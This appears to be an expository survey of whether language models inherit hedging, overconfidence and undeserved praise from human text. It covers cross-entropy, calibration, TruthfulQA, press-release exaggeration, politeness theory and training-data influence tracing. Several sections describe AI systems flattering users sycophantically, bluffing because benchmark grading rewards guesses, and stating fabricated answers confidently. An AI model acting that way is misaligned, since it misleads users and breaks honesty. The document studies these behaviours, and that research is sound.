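# Whether language models inherit hedging, overconfidence and false encouragement from human writing

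## What it means for a model to inherit a habit from human text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after a given stretch of text, and writes by picking one token after another. Developers fit it to a very large body of human writing. People habitually soften claims they could make outright, state guesses as facts, and praise work that does not deserve it. Chat assistants built from language models do the same. The models may have learned these habits from human writing, but the resemblance is weak evidence that they did, because a training procedure can also produce a human-looking habit that did not come from anyone's writing.

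An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure the writer is. Hedges ("perhaps", "I think") weaken a claim and boosters ("clearly", "definitely") strengthen it. Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the quality of the work do not warrant it. False encouragement is sycophancy in the form of undeserved praise or reassurance.

### Where people enter the training

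Most current models go through at least three stages of training, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes in order. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and forum posts, whose writers mostly had no language model in mind. The resulting base model continues text, so if it is given a question, it may answer or write another question.

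Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The objective is still next-token prediction, now applied to the answers. These answers may be written by people or by another model, in which case any human habit in them is inherited indirectly, through that model.

Preference training uses human judgements of responses rather than human writing. Annotators, or a model standing in for them, compare responses to a prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to those judgements and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a second model. With either method, a rater who enjoys compliments can push a model towards compliments without ever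 having written one. Some developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where people choose the problems and the marking scheme but contribute little else.

### Why predicting the next token copies habits

Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

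where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. In words: take something a person actually wrote, look up the probability the model gave it, and charge the model the negative logarithm of that probability.

Now fix a context, and suppose people continue it with "I think" in a fraction $f$ of cases and with "definitely" in the rest. If the model gives "I think" the probability $q$, its average loss is

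$$L(q) = -f \log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$$

The derivative, $-f/q + (1-f)/(1-q)$, is zero exactly where $q = f$, and that point is the minimum. So the loss is lowest when the model's probability for the phrase equals the phrase's frequency in that context. With $f = 0.7$ and natural logarithms:

- "I think" at 70%, "definitely" at 30%: loss = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61
- "I think" at 90%, "definitely" at 10%: loss = −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.76

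A model that hedges more or less often than people do has a higher loss, whether or not its claims are true. If people wrote "definitely" in three cases out of ten and were right only half of those times, the lowest-loss model would still write it in three cases out of ten. The loss also depends on wording as much as substance. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) criticises next-token loss for biasing models towards surface form, since it treats "mom" as an error where the text has "mother".

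The argument applies only to frequencies within a given context, though. A base model that matches its corpus perfectly will hedge after the opening of a medical abstract and make emphatic claims after the opening of an advertisement, so there is no single human rate of hedging for it to inherit. The rate also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable continuation, a habit with a 70% probability will appear every time, even though the model hasn't changed.

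*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) hints at how far this dependence on context goes. Zhou and colleagues inserted fifty epistemic markers into trivia prompts, so that a question about the capital of France ended with "I think it's...", and had GPT-3 complete the answer. Surprisingly, average accuracy was lower after phrases that strengthen a claim (40%) than after phrases that weaken it (47%). On one trivia set, "I'm certain it's..." gave 42% and "I would need to double check but maybe it's..." gave 56%. They also looked at a popular pretraining dataset and found that, on question-answering websites, markers of uncertainty tend to accompany answers, while markers of certainty tend to accompany questions. They suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that the models were mimicking those associations. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction (79% against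 82%).

### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so about 80% of the claims held at 80% confidence are true. If a model states ten answers at 90% confidence and nine are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. If only six are correct, accuracy is 60% and the model is overconfident by 30 points.

The comparison depends on which kind of confidence is used. Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers. The other kind is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which does not appear in the text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured the second kind by sampling fifty answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and using the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

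Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why pretraining should make this confidence accurate. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its top answers on those questions would lower its loss, so training that minimizes loss should make that shift. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such easy improvement remains, but they assume, with partial support, that real pretraining finds these improvements. Their data fit this assumption. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly, without working through a problem first, were well calibrated, whereas models further trained as assistants were often overconfident. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version after DPO.

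The same loss pushes a base model towards accurate probabilities for its answers and towards using "definitely" as often as human writers do, but the two need not agree. If human writers are overconfident, a base model can copy their overconfident wording while its probabilities stay roughly right.

### Inheritance, amplification and habits that training creates

A model inherits a habit when it shows the habit because the human text, demonstrations or ratings it learned from show it. It amplifies an inherited habit when it shows it more strongly than the human data does. If people hedge in 40% of answers to some kind of question and a model trained on those answers hedges in 70%, the model has inherited the habit and amplified it by 30 percentage points. Telling inheritance from amplification requires a human baseline on the same prompts, which many evaluations lack. One benchmark that Yang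 and colleagues used, which tests how far a model protects the user's self-image when it gives advice, includes a baseline of crowdsourced human replies scored by the same automated judge. Even then, people who reply to strangers on an advice forum may not write like the people whose text filled the rest of the training corpus.

Some habits need no human example. Kalai and colleagues show this for confident errors. They assume training text with no errors in it at all, and prove that a base model will still produce some:

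$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the rate at which the model generates errors. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which the same model, turned into a classifier, misjudges whether a statement is valid; $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements; and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining keeps small. With birthdays, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one for each person, so the middle term is close to zero, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even though every birthday in the text is correct.

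Grading then adds to the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.1) than admitting ignorance. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such benchmarks may end up with one that bluffs. The model need not have copied this habit from people, although students bluff on exams for the same reason. Rewriting the training text would do little about bluffing caused by the grading, but deducting nine points for each wrong answer would make a guess worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

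Kalai and colleagues list the copying of errors from the corpus ("garbage in, garbage out") as a separate cause, so a single confident but false sentence could come from either one.

### The claim as an argument

To say that models get their hedging, overconfidence or flattery from human writing is to assert four things at once:

1. The human text has the habit.
2. A base model trained on that text reproduces it.
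3. Later training keeps it or strengthens it.
4. Changing the data changes the habit.

To show that human text has the habit, one would count the markers in the text the developers actually used to train the model. For overconfidence, one would also check the marked claims against the truth. If claims with "definitely" turned out to be right nearly every time, the argument that models inherit overconfident wording from human text would fail. Laboratory experiments on how people talk are only indirect evidence about the training text.

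One can test a base model for inheritance by comparing its rate of hedging or praise with the corpus rate in similar contexts. Roughly equal rates would support inheritance, and a rate near zero would count against it. Base models are awkward to measure, partly because they can drift from the task. Yang and colleagues had to discard outputs in which the model made up its own questions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The base version of OLMo-7B scored about zero on three biases for which the paper reports base scores, but after fine-tuning its score on one of them rose to 0.53 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining creates a latent bias which fine-tuning brings out. That could be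 true, but the same explanation could be given for any habit that first appears after fine-tuning, so it needs support from something other than the base model's own score.

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, shows what later training does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each with a base model and at least one model trained further from the same weights. If a habit holds steady or grows from one checkpoint to the next, inheritance from human text remains plausible. If it vanishes after SFT and returns after preference training, the ratings are the more likely source. The answer can depend on which habit is measured. In SmolLM3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, SFT reduced capitulation, which is giving up a correct answer because the user objects, but increased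 agreement with the user's opinions.

The premise about changing the data matters most, because the other three could all be true by coincidence. The cleanest experiment would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models on different text and then fine-tune them in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive and swapped the fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction datasets, with three random seeds each. The finished models' biases clustered more by base model than by dataset. On a standard measure of cluster separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning data does not overwrite what came before. It is weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining text, because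 OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as corpus. The 32 biases tested also don't include hedging or praise.

### TruthfulQA and what became of it

The best-known early version of the argument concerns false beliefs rather than tone. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution, and it includes 817 questions written to provoke such answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative answer about glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

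The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. This is roughly what the cross-entropy argument implies, since a larger model fits its training text better, including the myths in it. But Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the wording of the remaining questions may have happened to trip up large models. Three checks gave evidence against this explanation. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, though it wasn't used to select the questions. Paraphrasing the questions changed the results little. And when the researchers edited one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual.

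The 2021 finding about model size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 note by the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, and that truthfulness seems to improve with scale even in recent base models. The creators are unsure whether this holds for the original task, in which the model writes its own answer without examples. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general capability, which suggests that later training removes some of what models copied during pretraining.

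Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, offers a way to reconcile the old and new results. Across eight models of the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a reasoning benchmark rose (a correlation of −0.989). The two rose together in larger models from several families, and TruthfulQA scores did not fall at any size in the Phi and Qwen3 families, which Amin classes as trained on curated data. If curation is the reason, this supports the premise that data matters. However, the paper is a single-author preprint based on correlations between public benchmark scores, and Amin grants that the comparison between Qwen generations cannot separate curation from other changes in training.

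The benchmark has also lost some authority. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with one that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then reported a classifier that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time using only six surface features, including negation, length and hedging. According to the paper's project page, that beats 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard, although the leaderboard scores answers to questions and the classifier never sees the questions. Negation contributes most to its accuracy, and removing the hedging feature lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. The original scoring favored caution more,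 because it counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model that gave that reply to all 817 questions would have had a perfect score for truthfulness.

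## How human writing expresses certainty, doubt and praise

A model can only inherit a habit from human text if the text contains it. Linguists and psychologists studied overstatement, hedging and flattery in people long before chat assistants existed, so the evidence for these habits is more than anecdotal. Much of it comes from laboratory studies, though, so it is only indirect evidence about published text.

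### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three errors that psychologists had been calling overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that fewer than half contain it.

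The same people can overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and slightly underestimate them on easy ones. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants eighteen ten-question quizzes each, and paid them both for good scores and for accurate predictions of the scores. On the hard quizzes, participants got an average of 0.71 questions right but believed, before seeing the answers, that they had got 1.50 right. On the easy quizzes, they got 8.86 right and believed they had got 8.64.

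The proposed explanation is that people have only a rough impression of how they did, and blend it with what they expected beforehand:

$$\text{estimated score} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

Here $m$ is the score a person expected before the quiz, $y$ is her impression of her score afterward, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on the earlier expectation. Suppose she expected 5, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and her impression is accurate. If she scores 1, she will estimate 1.8, and if she scores 9, she will estimate 8.2. People know even less about others' scores than about their own, so their guesses about others stay closer to the starting expectation. They therefore tend to think they do better than others on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, participants estimated, on average, that they had a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in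 a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon.

The premise that "people are overconfident" is therefore too broad. Overprecision comes closest to supporting it. The way researchers ask the question changes the size of overprecision but, according to Moore and Healy, doesn't turn it into underprecision. Overprecision is also the kind of overconfidence most likely to show in text, because a writer who says something is "definitely" true conveys how certain they are of it. Overplacement can show in comparisons ("our method outperforms all previous ones"), and overestimation in writers' assessments of their own work.

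Different kinds of overconfidence often can't be separated in a single sentence. Someone who is sure that absinthe is a precious stone is too certain of a belief and also too optimistic about having the right answer. Wording can also differ from belief, since a person can feel certain and write "I think", or feel unsure and leave it out. Studying overconfidence in human text therefore requires comparing what writers claimed with the evidence they had.

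### How findings gain strength on the way to the public

Science suits this comparison because several texts describe the same result. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the underlying papers and 668 news stories. For studies that found only a correlation, they ranked the wording of the main claim on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the weak end, "might increase cancer risk" is stronger, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top.

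Of these press releases, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Among releases about animals, cells or simulations, 36% drew stronger conclusions about humans than the paper did, and 40% of releases in the analysis of health advice gave more direct advice than the paper. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press releases. Exaggerated causal claims didn't clearly bring more news coverage. 57% of the releases with them were covered and 50% of the others were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

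Most of this has held up. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. They found exaggerated causal claims in 27% of the releases and the same strong link to exaggeration in the news (82% against 16%). The link for advice disappeared, perhaps because exaggerated advice was poorly defined. The definition would have included a warning not to eat too much chocolate if a press officer had added it.

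The percentages also depend on which wordings researchers treat as different. Readers don't consistently rank "might cause" above "linked to" or "associated with", so Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, counted only flat causal claims and "can cause" as overstatements. A reanalysis of the 2011 releases with a similar definition gave a rate of 19%. Bratton and colleagues found 28% in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015, just after Sumner's paper drew wide attention. They say the drop could be a coincidence. Whatever caused it, a rate that can halve in a year looks more like a convention of press offices than a fixed trait of human writers.

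All these figures use the paper as the baseline, but the papers overstate too. Bratton and colleagues found causal claims in about 40% of 168 correlational papers. *Position* (2024), an essay on causal inference, cites an automated analysis of about 38,000 observational studies in which 32% used direct causal language, mostly in their conclusions. It also cites a review of the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. Expert reviewers judged the causal language too strong in 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles. Some observational studies support a causal conclusion, so only the expert review directly estimates overstatement.

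Abstracts seem to state a paper's main result more strongly than discussions do. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each section stated the main result in thousands of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The discussion got the lowest rating in six of the eight journals, while the sections got similar ratings in the humanities and social science journals. No person checked the ratings, which weakens them as evidence about human writing. Thelwall argues that the lack of checking doesn't matter for his purpose, which is to learn how language models read papers.

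Medical researchers have done similar checks by hand for "spin", or reporting that makes results look better than they were. *Spin in dental publications* reviews studies that found spin in 30% to 86% of the publications they examined. In the abstracts of randomized trials, spin often meant concluding that two treatments work equally well only because the difference between them was not statistically significant. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* reports spin in 51.9% of reviews from three hand and upper-limb surgery journals, though the sample was only 54 reviews. These figures vary too widely to give a general rate, but they concern abstracts, which are often free to read when the full paper is not.

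One large study suggests the opposite. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with sentences about the same findings in US news stories. They trained a model on human ratings, and it scored the news versions as less certain after they controlled for field, journal and sentence length. Journalists were more likely to be vague about numbers, for instance by writing "roughly".

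This may not contradict Sumner and colleagues, since a news story can be vague about a number but still sound certain about a cause. Pei and Jurgens also matched sentences partly by shared words, which could have left out the most heavily rewritten claims. Still, a claim doesn't necessarily sound more certain with each step from the laboratory to the news.

### What a hedge is for

Hedges are an unreliable measure of doubt, because writers also use them for other reasons. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) summarises a 1996 account by the linguist Ken Hyland, in which scientists hedge to be precise and cautious, and also to anticipate objections. Hyland's 1998 book *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* distinguishes hedges that concern the content of a claim from hedges that concern the reader, and stresses that one word can do both.

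A researcher who writes "the treatment appears to reduce pain" may have weak data. She may have good data but want to protect her reputation in case the result doesn't replicate. Or she may be quite sure but want to leave her readers room to disagree, since some of them have published the opposite. This courtesy is easiest to see in criticism, where a referee who has no doubt that a paper needs a control group may write "perhaps the authors could consider adding a control group".

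Writers hedge out of doubt or courtesy, and counting hedges doesn't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how sure the writer was, or check later whether the claims were true. Claims hedged out of doubt should turn out false more often than unhedged ones, while claims hedged only out of courtesy should not. A model that predicts wording learns both uses together, and may write "perhaps" about something well established because people were polite in similar sentences.

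Counting hedges also misses doubt that writers express in other ways. Pei and Jurgens asked trained annotators to rate how certain scientific findings sounded, and the number of hedges correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.55). For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" openly expresses uncertainty but contains no hedge from their list. When they tried to predict the ratings of unseen findings from hedge words alone, the correlation was about zero (−0.02), partly because so few of the findings contained any.

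Subject to those limits, hedging clearly varies by field. In Thelwall's sample, nearly all articles in most journals used hedges, but a smaller share did in *Electronics* and in *Fractal and Fractional*, a mathematics journal, where boosters were more common. That is appropriate if a proof leaves less room for doubt than a survey. Claims were strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Hedging also varies by language. The smaller studies that Thelwall reviews found more hedging in English than in Malay writing on education, and more in German than in Chinese writing on applied linguistics.

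The rates also change over time, and since late 2022 it has been hard to tell whether a change comes from writers or from the language models they use. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. The paper suggests that writers' use of language models removed the hedges, because a change in research norms would also have raised the number of assertive verbs. That is possible, but Thelwall cites a count of hedges in 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* that found a decline between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that hedging fell in preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but rose in medical ones.

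Promotional language has grown at the same time. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, tracked 139 "hype" words across 17 million abstracts from 2000 to 2024 and found that their use rose in all 23 fields. The rise sped up after 2023, as did the use of words typical of language models, such as "delve". The list includes "significant" and "first", which are often plain description, so it overcounts boasting. Still, the long rise before 2023 came from human writers. Text from before late 2022 is a much cleaner baseline for tracing a model's habits to people.

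### Politeness and undeserved praise

The standard explanation of why people flatter each other is politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in *Politeness* (1987). They start from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Positive face is the wish that others approve of you, and negative face is the wish that they not impose on you. Criticism threatens the first and a request threatens the second. The speaker can go ahead bluntly, soften the act, hint, or say nothing. How much softening to expect depends on the weight of the threat:

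$$W = D + P + R$$

$D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and $R$ is how serious the act is in their culture. All three are high when a student has to tell a professor that her book is bad, so we should expect him to find something minor in it to praise.

Brown and Levinson's politeness theory covers hedges as well as praise, since a hedge can avoid imposing an opinion on the reader. The theory predicts that politeness depends on the relationship between writer and reader, so the amount of politeness in human writing varies, as the amount of hedging does. Critics, especially scholars of Japanese, have argued that Brown and Levinson mistook an individualistic, Western notion of face for a universal one.

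Experiments find that people inflate praise. In Bella DePaulo and Kathy Bell's *Truth and Investment* (1996), participants chose paintings they liked and disliked, then discussed them with an art student who claimed some of the paintings as her own. Some participants were told to be honest, some were told to be polite, and some were given no instructions. The artists did not get fully honest feedback about work they cared about, even from participants told to be honest. A few participants lied outright, but more often they avoided the question or mentioned only good points, giving a false overall impression through true remarks.

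The participants praised the artist's paintings too highly overall, but they still conveyed which ones they liked better. A listener who knows the convention of generous praise can allow for it. A language model might copy the generous level of praise without the small differences that showed the participants' real opinions.

White lies are also only some of the lies people tell. In a diary study from the same year, DePaulo and colleagues had 77 students and 70 other adults write down every lie they told for a week. The students reported about two lies a day and the other adults about one. In general, people told more lies to benefit themselves than to benefit the listener.

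Online ratings are closer to what a web corpus contains. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* (2015), found that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars, while about half a million hotels on the travel site TripAdvisor averaged 3.8. Politeness theory would predict higher ratings on Airbnb, where guests have often dealt with the owner in person and are rated in return. But several thousand properties listed on both sites had similar averages, although more of them had top ratings on Airbnb, so part of the gap must come from differences in what people were rating. High ratings can't show flattery unless we know how good the rooms were.

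Human vocabulary leans positive overall. Dodds and colleagues, in *Human Language Reveals a Universal Positivity Bias* (2015), collected about 100,000 frequent words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, news, song lyrics and Twitter. Native speakers gave about five million ratings of these words, on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). The typical word scored above the neutral 5 in all 24 collections. This is the broadest evidence of a positive bias in text, but also the least specific. People rated the words in isolation, so "good" counts as positive even in "not good enough". A preference for positive words also doesn't show that people give false praise, such as telling someone that a weak essay is excellent.

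### Who writes, and who stays silent

Text can be biased even if every writer is honest, because people choose whether to write. Suppose 100 people read a question on a forum:

| | Reply | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Don't know it | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If 27 of the 30 replies carry no hedge, at least 22 of those 27 come from people who know the answer, so most of the confidence is justified. If those who know are right and the others are wrong, 90% of the replies are unhedged and 83% are correct, so the writers are only slightly overconfident. If all 100 people had replied, and the 70 who didn't know had said so, 70% of the replies would have expressed doubt. Almost none of that doubt appears on the forum because most of the people who had it didn't reply.

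A model trained on these replies learns their tone and leaves 90% of its answers unhedged. If it knows only half of the answers and its hedges fall at random, 45 of every 100 answers will be wrong but sound sure. No writer on the forum gave such answers this often, because the writers could stay silent when they didn't know, while an assistant has to say something.

The numbers are invented, and real forums may be less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty tend to accompany answers on question-answering sites. A model might also pick up cues about which questions are hard. But what people find hard is different from what a model doesn't know, and nothing in the human replies indicates what the model doesn't know.

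Selection also affects praise. Ratings on Amazon often pile up at five stars, with a smaller pile at one star and little in between. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou, in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (2009), attribute this partly to people mostly buying what they expect to like, and partly to buyers with moderate opinions not writing reviews. When they had everyone in an experiment rate the same music album, the scores had a single peak. So selection can exaggerate hostility as well as enthusiasm, depending on what moves people to write.

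### Where people are blunt

Plenty of human text is unkind, including the smaller number of one-star reviews. Some forums exist for blunt judgement. On r/AmItheAsshole, a section of Reddit, people describe a conflict they were in and ask strangers who was at fault. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which uses 2,939 of these dilemmas collected from early 2025, describes the five standard verdicts. These include that the poster is the asshole and that everyone involved is. The strangers have no relationship with the poster to protect, and the poster has asked for a verdict, so they have less reason to flatter.

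Peer review is also a blunt genre, though a more formal one. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used it to help measure overstatement in machine-learning papers. Eight language models compared more than 10,000 claims from abstracts and introductions with the evidence in the body of the same paper, and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). When the models also saw a referee's comments, 51% of the scores rose and 33% fell, but the average rise was only 0.028. The comments made the models slightly more critical, but the scores are the models' own judgements, and the check against human judgement used only two evaluators with 30 items each.

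Human writing therefore has these habits to very different degrees. Overprecision and the preference for positive words appear to be general, but the evidence for overprecision concerns judgement more than wording, and the preference for positive words is mild. Wherever people can choose not to write, selection can strengthen or weaken these habits. Strong causal claims appear mostly in abstracts, conclusions and publicity, courtesy hedges in writing for colleagues, and inflated praise where the writer has to face the person concerned. A chat assistant answers a stranger's question, shows its answer to no one else, and often has to judge the stranger's own work. Little published human writing was produced in quite these conditions, so whether a model sounds like a forum expert, a press officer or a kind friend depends heavily on which of these genres its later training favours.

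## Overconfidence: stated certainty and actual accuracy

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. If the model had given one date a high probability, it would probably have repeated it, so its probabilities were spread out even though each answer sounded certain.

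A model's wording can be overconfident even when its probabilities are not. If models learn overconfidence from human text, it should appear in the confidence a base model states in words or numbers, and much less in its probabilities, because pretraining pushes those towards accuracy.

### People who ask and people who answer

For models to pick up overconfident wording from people, the people who give answers in the training text have to sound sure. Zhou and colleagues checked this on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites included in the Pile, a public pretraining dataset. They counted two phrases that express certainty and two that express doubt:

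| Phrases | Per million words of questions | Per million words of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

On these sites, people asking questions sounded surer than the people answering them, and a sample of posts suggests why. Many questioners wrote "I'm sure" when they didn't have the answer, either while admitting that they were stuck, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error" (34 cases), or to narrow the problem down (22 cases). People who answered often wrote "I think" out of politeness, as in "I think this should work for you" (25 cases).

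This could explain why GPT-3 gave fewer correct answers after confident phrases than after doubtful ones. On 53 questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's..." and 100% after many other phrases. Most of the loss in accuracy came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. Accuracy averaged 35% with such verbs and 47% with other verbs. It had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how unlikely a phrase was by the model's estimate.

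On three of the four question sets, when the model was right, it gave the right answer slightly less probability after a doubtful phrase (53% compared with 55% on one set). It also spread the remaining probability more evenly over the alternatives.

Percentages in the prompt were a poor guide to accuracy too. Adding "I'm 90% sure it's..." led to a correct answer 57% of the time on one trivia set. Raising the figure to 100% lowered the probability of the right answer in 21 of 28 combinations of phrase and question set. Zhou and colleagues also read 100 uses of "100%" in the Pile. Writers negated the phrase in 44 of them, and half of those 44 expressed doubt ("I'm not 100% sure"). Only 3 of the 100 claimed complete certainty.

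All this complicates the idea that models sound sure because people do. A model that copied the people who answer on these sites would hedge more than the people who ask. But the counts don't refute the idea. The two doubtful phrases appear about once in every 2,300 words of answers, so most answers probably contain neither, and a plain statement can sound sure without "I'm sure". The experiment also measured how models continue a phrase that a researcher wrote, which may have little to do with the phrases they would produce on their own. And OpenAI trained GPT-3 before the Pile came out, so the counts come from text that is at best similar to the model's training data.

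### Tracing a stated number to training texts

A more direct approach is to look for the training texts behind a particular statement of confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, built a method for this called TracVC. They applied it mainly to OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. It has four steps:

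1. The model answers a question. A second prompt then asks for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct.
2. A keyword search finds ten training texts that share words with the question and answer ("content texts"), and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave ("confidence texts"). The researchers search the pretraining data and the later training data separately.
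3. They estimate how much each text influenced the exchange.
4. They compare every content text with every confidence text and count which had more influence.

The third step relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is what a training program uses to adjust the model so that the text becomes more probable. If two texts have gradients pointing the same way, training on one also makes the other more probable. So the influence of a training text $d$ on the exchange $z$ (question, answer, request and stated number) is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

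$$\psi(d, z) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d) \cdot \nabla \ell(z)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(d) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(z) \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that training on the text would also have made the exchange more probable. A value near 0 means that it would have made almost no difference. The fourth step then gives the content-over-confidence ratio:

$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the content text has more influence}}{\text{comparisons in which the confidence text has more influence}}$$

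With ten texts on each side, each question yields 100 comparisons. Over five sets of questions, with pretraining and later data combined, the ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, so content texts won about 59% of the comparisons for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one. The ratio for an older model, OLMo-7B, was 1.16. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may be imitating how people talk about confidence and relying too little on the question. They also suspect that larger models are more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one 13B model and two 7B models are too few to show that.

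The method has serious limits, most of which Xia and colleagues acknowledge. Keyword search misses texts that make the same point in different words, and ten texts per group is an arbitrary number. A text can also belong to both groups. Influence estimates for single texts are noisy and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without the text. Different summaries of the same scores can also disagree. For OLMo2-13B, content texts had the higher average influence but scored lower in most of the comparisons.

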